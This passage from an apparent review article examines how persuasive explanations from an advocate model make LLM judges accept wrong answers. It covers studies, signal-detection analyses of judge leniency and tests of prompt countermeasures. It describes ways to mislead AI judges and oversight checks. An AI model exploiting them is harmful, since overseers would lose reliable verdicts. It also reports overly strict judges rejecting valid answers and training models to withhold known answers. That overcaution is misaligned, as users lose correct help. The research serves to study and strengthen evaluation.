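|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight downloadable models | 46.1% | 25.0% | 32.3% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini | 33.7% | 27.3% | 9.0% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
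| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | 22.6% | 16.7% |

The downloadable models, which have between 2 and 32 billion parameters, account for most of the overall fall. Across the six commercial models, the average correct rejection rate fell by only about 1.5 points with plain justifications, because gains for two nearly offset losses for the other four. The headline figure of 12.7 points is therefore a poor estimate of the fall a developer would see with a commercial judge.

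### Criterion and discriminability

A judge that rejects fewer wrong answers may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it may have become more lenient. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two changes. It assumes the judge forms an impression of how right each answer seems and accepts the answer if that impression is above some threshold. It also assumes that the impressions of right answers and of wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves with the same spread.

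Discriminability, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. A judge with a *d′* of zero cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. At zero, the judge makes both kinds of error equally often. A negative criterion means that it leans toward accepting, and a positive one that it leans toward rejecting. Cai and colleagues calculate both from the two rejection rates:

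*d′* = *z*(share of wrong answers rejected) − *z*(share of right answers rejected)

*c* = ½ [*z*(share of wrong answers rejected) + *z*(share of right answers rejected)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It is zero for 50%, negative for smaller shares and positive for larger ones.

Without explanations, the average rejection rates were 42.4% for wrong answers and 23.3% for right ones. The corresponding *z* values are −0.192 and −0.729:

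*d′* = −0.192 + 0.729 = 0.54

*c* = ½ (−0.192 − 0.729) = −0.46

With plain justifications, the rates were 29.7% and 12.6%, and the *z* values are −0.533 and −1.146:

*d′* = −0.533 + 1.146 = 0.61

*c* = ½ (−0.533 − 1.146) = −0.84

Discriminability barely changed, while the criterion moved a long way toward acceptance. Cai and colleagues get nearly the same result when they average the changes calculated for each judge. The criterion shifted by −0.39 (95% confidence interval −0.50 to −0.29), and discriminability rose by 0.04 (−0.16 to +0.26). The judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones may therefore have improved or declined modestly.

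A *d′* of 0.54 is low. Even with a neutral criterion, a judge with that discriminability would accept only about 61% of right answers and reject only about 61% of wrong ones. The questions were hard, and the judges averaged just 52% correct when answering them unaided.

The judges were too lenient, because more than half of the proposed answers were wrong. Accepting most answers would have been reasonable if nearly all of them had been right. The judges already accepted too many before they saw any explanation, and the explanations led them to accept even more without clearly helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. This fits the definition of undue influence well.

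### Empty and mismatched explanations

Extra text alone does not explain the shift. Empty explanations in JUPE mention "key visual elements" and careful analysis but name nothing in the picture. They made the judges slightly stricter, moving the criterion by +0.08.

Explanations borrowed from another question in the same field had a much larger effect. They moved the criterion by +0.95 on average and made all 14 judges stricter. The judges rejected 74.5% of wrong answers, up from 42.4%, but they also rejected more than half of the right ones. Their discriminability hardly changed. Human raters found the borrowed texts easy to read, scoring them 4.08 out of 5 on average, but gave them only 1.88 for coherence as support for the answer, so fluent writing alone was not enough to persuade the judges.

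The judges seem to have taken an explanation that fit an answer as a sign that the answer was right. That is a weak sign when a model can write a fitting explanation for almost any answer. Whether the model writing the persuasive text could see the image made little difference. Judges rejected 29.6% of wrong answers when it could see the image and 30.1% when it had only the earlier reasoning.

On average, rhetoric did not make the advocate more persuasive. Three models rated how much each persuasive technique relied on something other than evidence, and these ratings did not correlate with the fall in correct rejections. Threats lowered the rate of correct rejections by 15.2 points, dense factual detail by 14.4, and appeals to positive emotion, the least effective technique, by 9.1. The judges also differed widely in which techniques affected them most. Filtering out manipulative language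 would therefore leave most of the problem in place, because a calm explanation of a wrong answer works about as well.

Visual cues can add to the effect. In a further test on questions about everyday scenes, 12 judges correctly rejected wrong answers 73.0% of the time with no explanation and 57.5% of the time with a plain one. Adding a red box around the object named in the answer lowered the rate to 50.3%. The box showed only where the object was, whether or not the answer was right.

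### Easy questions and the two judges that resisted

Cai and colleagues tested whether the judges relied on the explanations only because they could not answer the questions themselves. For 70 easier questions, they had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers, with persuasive arguments for each. The judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly when asked directly. They rejected 83.7% of the wrong answers without an argument and about 77% with one.

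The fall is roughly half as large as on the harder questions, which agrees with Anagnostidis and Bulian's finding that knowledge protects a judge. But the protection is incomplete. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all of the easy questions correctly, yet it rejected only 86.4% of the wrong answers before reading any argument, and that rate fell by 6.2 points afterwards. A judge can evidently know the answer to a question and still fail to use that knowledge when ruling on someone else's answer.

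Two judges did not become more lenient on the main set. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, hardly responded to what the explanations contained. Its criterion rose by about 0.12 with plausible explanations and by 0.11 with empty ones, and mismatched explanations moved it less than they moved any other judge. Without explanations, it was the best of the 14 judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a *d′* of about 1.6.

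Unaided accuracy cannot explain why the explanations moved Gemini 3.1 Pro least. Gemini 3 Flash answered more questions correctly on its own (73.9%, against 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro), yet plain justifications lowered Flash's correct rejection rate from 40.6% to 33.0%. A difference in reasoning settings might matter more. The researchers ran each commercial model at the lowest level of reasoning it allowed, which was "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, "minimal" for the other Gemini models and no reasoning at all for the GPT models. Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore have reasoned more than any other judge before ruling.

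GPT-5.6 Luna improved when it had an explanation to read. Its *d′* rose by 0.50 with plain justifications, but it also rose by 0.29 with empty ones, so at least part of the gain did not come from useful information. Luna was a poor judge to begin with, and it still accepted more than 60% of wrong answers that came with a plain justification. On the separate set of everyday scenes, explanations made it more lenient, as they did most other judges. Its resistance therefore seems to depend on the questions, and a single benchmark is weak evidence that any model is immune.

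### Long reasoning chains

The explanations in JUPE were about 100 words long and read like finished arguments. The raw reasoning of recent models is longer and often includes doubts, guesses and changes of mind. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave ten judges a proposed answer, either alone or with the reasoning that led to it. They used 500 questions from each of four sets, two factual and two mathematical.

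On Natural Questions, one of the factual sets, the model Qwen3-8B got 23.2% of its answers right. The paper reports each type of error as a share of all answers. We divide these by the shares of right and wrong answers to get rates comparable with JUPE's, then use the same formulas to calculate discriminability and criterion. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without the reasoning, then with it.

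| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50%, then 14% | 16%, then 4% | 1.02, then 0.65 | −0.50, then −1.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55%, then 77% | 9%, then 25% | 1.49, then 1.40 | −0.62, then 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71%, then 92% | 9%, then 44% | 1.88, then 1.59 | −0.37, then 0.64 |

Qwen3-8B, judging answers produced by the same model, became far more lenient. One wrong answer was about a woman in the music video for Green Day's "21 Guns". In its reasoning, the model placed the song on the wrong album and then built a consistent story around a fan who supposedly appeared in the video. Tu and colleagues point out that reasoning can remain coherent after an early error, and that a weak judge may detect only the coherence.

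The two stronger judges became stricter, and their overall accuracy rose, from 63.4% to 76.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 75.8% to 84.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tu and colleagues take such gains as a sign that strong judges can use the reasoning to find errors, but the calculation above suggests that the gains came from strictness. Since 77% of the answers were wrong, almost any judge could raise its accuracy by rejecting more of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected nearly half of the right answers after reading the reasoning behind them. Better error-finding should have improved discriminability, but it did not improve for either judge. The small declines in discriminability may be chance, since only 116 of the answers were right.

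The opposite distortion appears on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems on which 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. When the Qwen3-8B judge saw the reasoning, its accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6% because it accepted 99% of all answers, most of which were right. It also accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the reasoning.

Every judge, including the strong ones that had been strict with a weaker model's reasoning, became more likely to accept wrong answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1. This fits the 2024 arithmetic test, where visible mistakes in the working probably helped the judge recognize wrong answers. Less capable models make more of these mistakes, so judges see fewer of them as the models they supervise improve.

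Tu and colleagues also edited the reasoning to see what affected the judges' verdicts. Inserting true but irrelevant facts, which broke the flow, made nearly all judges more likely to reject the answer. Replacing those facts with false ones increased rejections further. The judges therefore responded to whether the facts were true, but they also penalised disjointed reasoning, even though disjointedness has no bearing on whether the final answer is correct.

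### Which models the evidence covers

The oldest judges in these experiments, Llama2, Mixtral and Falcon, date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores near 0.9 should not be taken as typical of today's models. Tu and colleagues tested more recent judges, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. JUPE tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna, but with little or no reasoning before the verdict, whereas several of the newest models always reason before they answer.

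The effect of size has also changed since Llama2. In JUPE, plain justifications moved the criterion by −1.01 for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, −0.77 for the 8-billion and −0.60 for the 32-billion. The larger InternVL3.5 model was also harder to move, although the three Gemma 3 models followed no clear order. Larger judges are therefore not generally easier to influence, and the pattern in Llama2 may have come from how its developers trained it.

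Asking judges to reason before ruling did not remove the effect in JUPE, though more reasoning might protect newer judges. Cai and colleagues tested this format and, separately, three numerical rating scales. In these tests, explanations still raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.08 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the original format.

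## Telling the judge to be critical

The easiest countermeasure is to add a warning to the judge's prompt. Anagnostidis and Bulian tested three warnings. The system prompt was either "You are a helpful assistant" alone or that sentence followed by one of the warnings. The judge's reply either began normally or began with a sentence setting the advocate's opinion aside, and the prompt contained either five solved examples or none. The researchers ran all 16 combinations on three judges, with and without the advocate's explanation, which gave 96 influence scores.

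One warning tells the judge to ignore the advocate completely, while the other two only ask for scrutiny. The "suspicious" prompt adds, "When given extra explanation, be critical about it." The "critical" prompt tells the judge to be very critical of any additional opinion and explanation, and to accept it only "if it makes sense and is backed by reliable sources."

A judge that took this condition literally would reject nearly everything the advocate wrote, because the advocate was not told to cite sources and its bare opinions included no reasons. The judge would then give the same answers it would give unaided and score close to the floor of about 0.32.

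### Small changes in both directions

None of the three judges came near the floor. The table shows the scores for the two warnings without the special opening or the examples. The last two columns give the residual influence, which exceeds 1 where a warning increased the influence.

| Judge and what it read | Plain prompt | Suspicious | Critical | Residual, suspicious | Residual, critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
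| Llama2, explanation | 0.865 | 0.912 | 0.892 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Mixtral, explanation | 0.885 | 0.853 | 0.860 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Falcon, explanation | 0.845 | 0.823 | 0.820 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Llama2, opinion only | 0.938 | 0.958 | 0.958 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Mixtral, opinion only | 0.922 | 0.882 | 0.725 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Falcon, opinion only | 0.797 | 0.782 | 0.828 | 0.97 | 1.06 |

When the advocate explained its answer, the warnings removed about 5% of its influence on Mixtral and Falcon but increased its influence on Llama2. The stronger wording was not consistently better than the milder one.

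The only large effect is on Mixtral's response to bare opinions, where the critical wording removed a third of the influence. Perhaps Mixtral applied the condition that an argument must make sense. A bare opinion fails that test because it offers no reasons or sources, whereas a fluent explanation can seem to pass. If so, this kind of warning protects a judge best against advocates that explain the least, and does little against an argument that makes sense but is wrong.

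The judges also had to reply with a letter alone, so they could not write out the scrutiny that the warnings asked for.

### How far to trust the reversals

Most of the differences are small and the paper gives no error bars, so it is unclear whether warnings help Mixtral and harm Llama2. Each score rests on 1,513 questions and roughly 5,200 arguments, one for each answer option. Arguments about the same question are not independent, so a cautious calculation counts questions instead, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.02 to 0.03 for the difference between two scores. The true margin may be narrower, because every prompt used the same questions and a question-by-question comparison would remove some of the noise.

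By this rough standard, Mixtral's drop of 0.197 on bare opinions is far too large to be chance, and Llama2's rise of 0.047 under the suspicious wording is also well outside the margin. Falcon's two drops with explanations, 0.022 and 0.025, fall within it. Most of the other changes are close to its limit.

A second weakness of Llama2's reversal is that it depends on a baseline of 0.865. The same judge and advocate scored 0.927 in the comparison of model sizes, and against that baseline both warnings would have lowered the influence. The gap between the two baselines is unexplained and larger than either warning's effect on Llama2.

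The researchers also tried only one phrasing of each warning. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that finding out whether a judge's decisions depend on the wording of its instruction requires varying that wording. In the 2024 grid, Mixtral scored 0.882 and 0.725 on bare opinions under two warnings with much the same purpose. A third phrasing might have produced a score between these two or outside that range.

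Finally, the scores combine right and wrong proposals, so Mixtral may have rejected more wrong proposals, more right ones, or both. The grid is good evidence that neither warning worked reliably across the three judges, but poor evidence that Llama2 belongs to a class of models that warnings make worse.

### Five sentences for newer judges

Cai and colleagues tested five countermeasures on ten of their 14 image-reading judges: seven downloadable models, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini. They counted right and wrong answers separately. The ten did not include Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two judges that did not become more lenient on the main question set.

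Each countermeasure is a single sentence added to the judging instruction. The table shows the average results with persuasive explanations, and the discriminability (*d′*) and criterion (*c*) calculated from the average rates.

| Added sentence | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no explanation to read | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
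| None | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
| "Be conservative in accepting the candidate answer as correct." | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| "Determine your own answer before verifying the candidate." | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 | −0.86 |
| "The explanation may bias you." | 25.3% | 11.7% | 0.53 | −0.93 |
| "The explanation may be persuasive." | 25.2% | 11.2% | 0.55 | −0.94 |
| "Summarize the explanation before evaluating the candidate." | 24.2% | 11.8% | 0.49 | −0.94 |

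The conservative instruction raised the rate at which the judge rejected wrong answers by 6.0 percentage points (a 25% relative increase), and having the judge answer first raised it by 3.1 points (13%). The explanations had lowered the rate by 15.8 points, so the conservative instruction recovered about 38% of the loss and answering first recovered about 20%. Warning the judge that the explanation might bias or persuade it raised the rate by less than one point.

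The results were similar when the judges read ordinary chain-of-thought explanations instead of persuasive ones. The conservative instruction raised the share of wrong answers they rejected from 24.1% to 30.8%, and answering first raised it to 26.8%.

None of the five sentences did as well, on average, as removing the explanation. Judges that saw only the answer rejected 40.2% of the wrong ones, though they also rejected twice as many right answers as judges that read an explanation. A developer can't remove the explanation if the judge needs the advocate's information. But if the judge can check an answer directly against the image, leaving out the explanation is a fair baseline to compare any warning against.

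### Stricter or better at telling answers apart?

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that a change in criterion and a change in discriminability call for different remedies. A prompt that only makes the judge more suspicious changes its criterion, and the developer should then consider where to set it.

On average, the conservative instruction mostly raised the threshold. The criterion moved from −0.95 to −0.79, about a third of the way back to its level without explanations, while discriminability rose only from 0.52 to 0.55. Cai and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these tests, and a change of 0.03 is much too small to interpret in a sample of 96 wrong and 84 right answers.

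Judges accepted fewer right answers with either countermeasure than when they read the explanations without one. Acceptance fell from 88.7% to 85.7% with the conservative instruction and to 86.7% when judges answered first. The paper's summary instead reports increases of 11% and 12%, because it compares these judges with judges that saw no explanation, and the explanations had already made judges more willing to accept right answers.

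The averages also depend heavily on two models. The next table shows how much two of the instructions changed each judge's rejection rates, in percentage points, compared with when the judge read the explanation without a countermeasure.

| Judge | Conservative: wrong answers rejected | Conservative: right answers rejected | Answer first: wrong answers rejected | Answer first: right answers rejected |
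|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1.7 | −0.3 | +6.6 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.1 | −3.0 | −0.2 | −2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +1.8 | +0.7 | +1.4 | −0.4 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | +4.0 | +0.3 | +3.8 | +0.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −1.0 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.3 | +0.1 | +2.4 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +1.8 | −0.4 | +3.0 | +2.5 |
| Gemma 3-4B | +21.6 | +14.7 | +10.6 | +9.7 |
| Gemma 3-12B | +22.7 | +15.0 | +1.0 | +3.1 |
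| Gemma 3-27B | +5.6 | +2.8 | +2.1 | +3.6 |

The conservative instruction improved Gemma 3-12B by 22.7 points and Gemma 3-4B by 21.6, which together make up nearly three quarters of the total gain. The other eight judges improved by about two points on average, so a developer who expects a 25% improvement from the instruction will probably be disappointed.

Gemma 3-12B is a clear example of a shifted threshold. With the conservative instruction, it rejected about 47 of the 96 wrong answers, up from 25, but also about 21 of the 84 right ones, up from 8. Its criterion rose from −0.97 to −0.36, close to the −0.32 it had without explanations, so the instruction undid nearly all the leniency that the explanations had caused. Its discriminability stayed at 0.64, which means it got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

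InternVL3.5-8B hardly responded to any of the five sentences. The explanations had cut its rejection of wrong answers from 41.7% to 12.5%, and none of the sentences raised that rate above 12.7%. The conservative instruction lowered it by 1.0 point, or one answer in 96, which is better described as no effect than as harm.

Some judges respond readily to wording about strictness. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) changed the threshold wording given to four safety judges from strict to lenient. Between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts changed, and at least 99% of those changes were from unsafe to safe, as expected. Even among cases classed as clear, 30% to 68% of verdicts changed. Alloula and colleagues, however, had found that safety judges barely responded when the definition of "unsafe" changed. It may therefore be easier to make a judge stricter or more lenient than to make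 it apply a different standard.

### Answering first

There is a better reason to ask the judge for its own answer than to ask it to be strict. If the judge answers independently, it can compare its answer with the advocate's, and a mismatch is a reason to reject the advocate's answer however convincing the explanation sounds. This should help only if the judge can answer the question and its mistakes differ from the advocate's.

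Gemini 3 Flash, which had the best unaided accuracy of the 14 judges, fits this account. Answering first raised its rejection rate by 6.6 points for wrong answers but only 0.2 points for right ones. With chain-of-thought explanations, the rate rose by 7.3 points for wrong answers and did not change for right ones. Better discrimination would produce this pattern, although the gain amounts to about seven answers.

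GPT-5.4 mini gained only 1.4 points. It had written the candidate answers itself, so its own answer would often have repeated the mistake it was supposed to catch. Developers who use copies of one model as both advocate and judge can expect the same problem.

A judge's ability does not fully explain how much it gains from answering first. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which answered 65.6% of the questions correctly on its own, gained nothing when the explanations were persuasive but 6.3 points when they were chain-of-thought. Gemma 3-4B had the lowest unaided accuracy of the 14 judges, 38.3%, and gained 10.6 points. But its rate of rejecting right answers rose by nearly as much, so it seems to have become stricter without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

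This was also a weak test of the idea. Cai and colleagues put the sentence just before an instruction to output only the verdict, so the judges could not write down their own answers. The prompt already contained the candidate and its explanation, which could influence the answer the judge was meant to reach independently. A stronger test would have the judge write down its answer before seeing the candidate.

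Letting judges reason in writing before their verdict is probably not enough by itself. In a separate test, researchers had six downloadable judges reason step by step before giving one of the usual four verdicts. Even with no explanation to read, the judges rated wrong answers more favourably after reasoning (0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they answered directly (0.56). With a plain explanation, the ratings were 0.73 after reasoning and 0.70 when answering directly. However, the prompt asked the judges to reason about the candidate answer, not to produce an independent one.

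Telling the judge to summarise the explanation had the least predictable effects. It raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by 15.4 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 10.9 for Gemini 3 Flash, though both also rejected more right answers. Gemma 3-12B rejected fewer wrong answers (15.8%, down from 25.8%) and more right ones (12.5%, up from 9.8%), and chain-of-thought explanations produced the same pattern. The average effect is close to zero, which hides both the gains and the losses.

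### What strictness costs

Whether to make a judge stricter depends on how many of the answers it evaluates are wrong. In JUPE, more than half of the answers were wrong. Suppose instead that an advocate is right 90% of the time, and that the conservative instruction still raises the rejection rate by 6.0 points for wrong answers and 3.0 points for right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge would reject 6 more of the 100 wrong ones, but also 27 more of the 900 right ones. The instruction would lower the judge's accuracy, though that might be acceptable if approving a wrong answer is very harmful.

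*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found a similar trade-off in judging agents. Judges warned about the agents' written reasoning gave fewer false approvals but still gave some, and greater resistance often meant recognising fewer genuine successes.

When a model is trained on a judge's verdicts, a stricter judge can teach it to withhold answers it knows. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examines judges that grade a model's factual answers without a reference answer, when the model can also decline to answer. At the default threshold, judges rewarded, and so taught, 7 to 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions, but almost never led the model to withhold an answer it knew. At a much stricter threshold, they taught only about one wrong answer per 100, but the trained models withheld 20 to 44 known answers per 100 new questions.

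The researchers changed the threshold directly rather than through a warning, so the figures don't measure how much harm a particular prompt would do. They do show that wrongful rejections can be harmful, even though a wrongful acceptance is usually worse. A single lost reward matters little, but a judge that repeatedly rejects the same kind of right answer can teach a model to stop giving it.

Adding more judges might not help, because judges tend to reject the same right answers. In the same experiments, when one judge rejected a right answer, most of the other judges also rejected it 61% to 88% of the time, compared with 16% to 36% when that judge accepted it.

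*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) calls one form of this problem a "paranoia tax", in which a judge rejects derivations that are valid but concise. It advises keeping the rules for criticism minimal and not demanding unnecessary proofs. The 2024 critical prompt goes against that advice by demanding reliable sources. A sound two-line argument about everyday objects seldom cites a source, so a judge that enforced the rule would reject it along with the bad ones.

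These drawbacks are easy to miss if an experiment reports only an overall score. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* recommends reporting a judge's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates separately, with uncertainty intervals that treat verdicts on the same question as related. The 2024 grid provides neither, and JUPE's tests of countermeasures provide only the separate rates.

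### Criteria written in advance

An instruction to "be critical" doesn't specify what to criticize, so the judge may apply different criteria to each answer. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, call this situational preference. To measure its effects, they collected 650 questions with six answers each and had judges compare every pair of answers in both orders. They measured the share of pairs whose verdict changed with the order, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking.

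Judges were often inconsistent when one model had written all six answers and the answers were similar in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 judges, contradicted itself on 25% of pairs of these answers. Graduate-level human annotators were inconsistent on 33%, although different people judged the two orders.

The researchers then had a judge write out its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair. Fixing the criteria this way reduced the first measure of inconsistency by 16.1% and the second by 11.0%, but most of the inconsistency remained.

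Steadier verdicts are not necessarily more accurate. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and often wrong. Feng and colleagues argue that consistency is still informative, because contradictory verdicts cannot all be right, and they found a strong correlation between inconsistency and error across the 13 models (0.88, where 1 is perfect). But this does not establish that making one model more consistent will make it more accurate, because better models may simply be both more consistent and more often right.

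The experiment had no advocate either. In principle, written criteria could protect a judge from one, because an advocate cannot influence criteria that the judge set before reading the argument. The protection would depend on what the criteria require. Requiring the answer to name the seat of the national government would help a judge dismiss the case for Toronto, but requiring it to come with clear and relevant reasons would help the advocate.

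Giving judges criteria had little effect in the closest test with explanations. On 100 of JUPE's questions, Cai and colleagues told five judges to assess correctness, fit with the image and quality of explanation together. When answers came with a plain explanation, the judges rejected 35.3% of wrong answers, compared with 33.6% under the usual instruction, and 12.8% of right answers under both. However, these three general criteria were the same for every question, whereas Feng and colleagues' judges wrote specific criteria for each question.

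## Telling the judge to disregard the advocate

A developer can also tell the judge to ignore the advocate instead of scrutinising it. Anagnostidis and Bulian tried two ways of doing this. The first was a disregard instruction in the system prompt, which began "Completely ignore any additional explanation and opinions provided" and went on to limit the judge to the information in the question. The second was a disregard opening in the judge's own reply, which explicitly set aside the opinions in the prompt.

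The results table labels the opening "CoT", short for chain-of-thought, and Anagnostidis and Bulian credit "appropriate chain-of-thought prompting" with the only significant reductions for Llama2 and Mixtral. The label is misleading because the judge wrote only a statement that it would disregard the advocate, followed by its answer. The scores therefore measure the effect of that statement, not the effect of reasoning.

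### The opening did more than the instruction

The table gives the influence scores when the advocate explained its answer and the prompt contained no solved examples. Residual influence is in brackets.

| Countermeasure | Llama2 | Mixtral | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.865 | 0.885 | 0.845 |
| Disregard instruction | 0.897 (1.06) | 0.870 (0.97) | 0.863 (1.03) |
| Disregard opening | 0.775 (0.84) | 0.828 (0.90) | 0.767 (0.85) |
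| Suspicious warning and opening | 0.760 (0.81) | 0.725 (0.72) | 0.818 (0.95) |
| Critical warning and opening | 0.795 (0.87) | 0.735 (0.74) | 0.785 (0.89) |
| Disregard instruction and opening | 0.860 (0.99) | 0.870 (0.97) | 0.800 (0.91) |

The disregard instruction had almost no effect by itself. A judge that obeyed it would have scored about 0.32, and none of the three scored below 0.86. Influence rose slightly for Llama2 and Falcon and fell slightly for Mixtral. Only Llama2's change, a rise of 0.032, exceeds the rough margin of error of 0.02 to 0.03, and it depends on the same doubtful baseline as its apparent reaction to the warnings.

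The opening lowered the advocate's influence on all three judges by 0.057 to 0.090, more than chance would explain, but it removed only 10% to 16% of the influence above the floor.

Of the 16 prompts, the one combining the suspicious warning with the opening worked best for Mixtral, but it still left almost three quarters of the advocate's influence in place. The residual influence was (0.725 − 0.318) / (0.885 − 0.318), or 0.72. For Llama2, the combination was hardly better than the opening alone, and for Falcon, adding the warning cancelled most of the opening's benefit.

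Adding the disregard instruction to the opening made the opening less effective for every judge. Llama2's score rose from 0.775 to 0.860, close to where it had been with no countermeasure. This is hard to explain if the two messages simply reinforce each other. Anagnostidis and Bulian tried only one wording of each, so the effect may be specific to those wordings.

Both methods worked better against bare opinions. The disregard instruction lowered Llama2's score from 0.938 to 0.835 and Mixtral's from 0.922 to 0.787, which removed 17% and 22% of the influence. The suspicious warning and the opening together lowered Llama2's score to 0.623, which removed about half of the influence, the largest reduction in the grid. Neither method had much effect on Falcon in this setting.

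Recent Claude models do not accept such openings, and the 2026 experiments discussed below all use instructions.

### What full disregard would cost

Ignoring the advocate made sense in the 2024 experiment, where the advocate was right only a quarter of the time on four-option questions. In ordinary use, an advocate is usually meant to give the correct answer. If the advocate is right 90% of the time and the judge on its own is right 70% of the time, a judge that ignores the advocate is 20 percentage points less accurate than one that always agrees with it.

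Telling the judge to disregard the advocate does the most harm when the advocate has information that the judge lacks. On the QuALITY questions, a judge that used only the information in the question would have had to guess most of the plot.

Telling the judge to disregard something makes the most sense when it should not affect the verdict but the developer has not removed it from the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) studies a common example, a score left over from an earlier round of judging.

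### Earlier scores in the prompt

Eight judges rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as acceptance. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality. In one condition, the prompt contained no history. In another, it described the text as a revision and listed an attempt number and a prior score. The prompt presented this score as genuine, but it was a random number between 0 and 3.99.

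| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
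| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when shown the history, though the change was tiny for two of them. The two largest changes came from commercial models. Among the three Llama models, the change did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The attempt number and the word "revision" appeared along with the score, so the experiment cannot show how much of the change the score itself caused.

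It is also debatable whether the judges should have ignored the scores. Nothing in their input showed that the scores were random, and a low score from another evaluator is normally some evidence of a problem. This reasoning no longer applies once the prompt includes an instruction to disregard the score.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested such an instruction on GPT-4.1 with a single summarisation task. They told the judge to rely solely on the scoring criteria and disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. The warning also included the line "Metadata MUST NOT influence your judgment." In a separate prompt, they asked the judge to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring. For each version of the prompt, they collected 100 scores without the history and 100 with each of four prior scores (1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9).

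| Prompt | Average without history | Average with history | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | −0.462 to −0.395 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | −0.703 to −0.565 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.479 to −0.435 |

The warning did not reduce the drop. It raised GPT-4.1's average score with history from 3.817 to 4.043, which crossed the threshold for acceptance, but it also raised the score without history by about as much. A developer who looked only at the scores with history would wrongly think that the warning had reduced the drop.

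Under the original prompt, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for every extra point in the prior score. With the warning, its score was nearly the same whatever the prior score was, but the model still marked the text down when a history was present. Step-by-step analysis made both problems worse, and the score then rose by about 0.51 for every extra point in the prior score.

These results come from one model and one text, so they can show that such a warning sometimes fails, but not how often.

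### A case where the warning helped

Kapetanovic and colleagues got a better result with real data, 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had labelled about half of them correctly. GPT-4.1 then labelled the messages again, with and without an earlier label in the prompt.

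The earlier label in the prompt was always wrong. For the 222 messages the classifier had mislabelled, it was the classifier's own label. For the other 219, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random. The table shows how many messages GPT-4.1 labelled correctly.

| Prompt | Classifier's errors (222), no earlier label | Classifier's errors, wrong label shown | Classifier's successes (219), no earlier label | Classifier's successes, wrong label shown |
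|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 | 25 | 167 | 150 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 82 | 50 | 149 | 137 |
| Warning | 66 | 50 | 163 | 163 |

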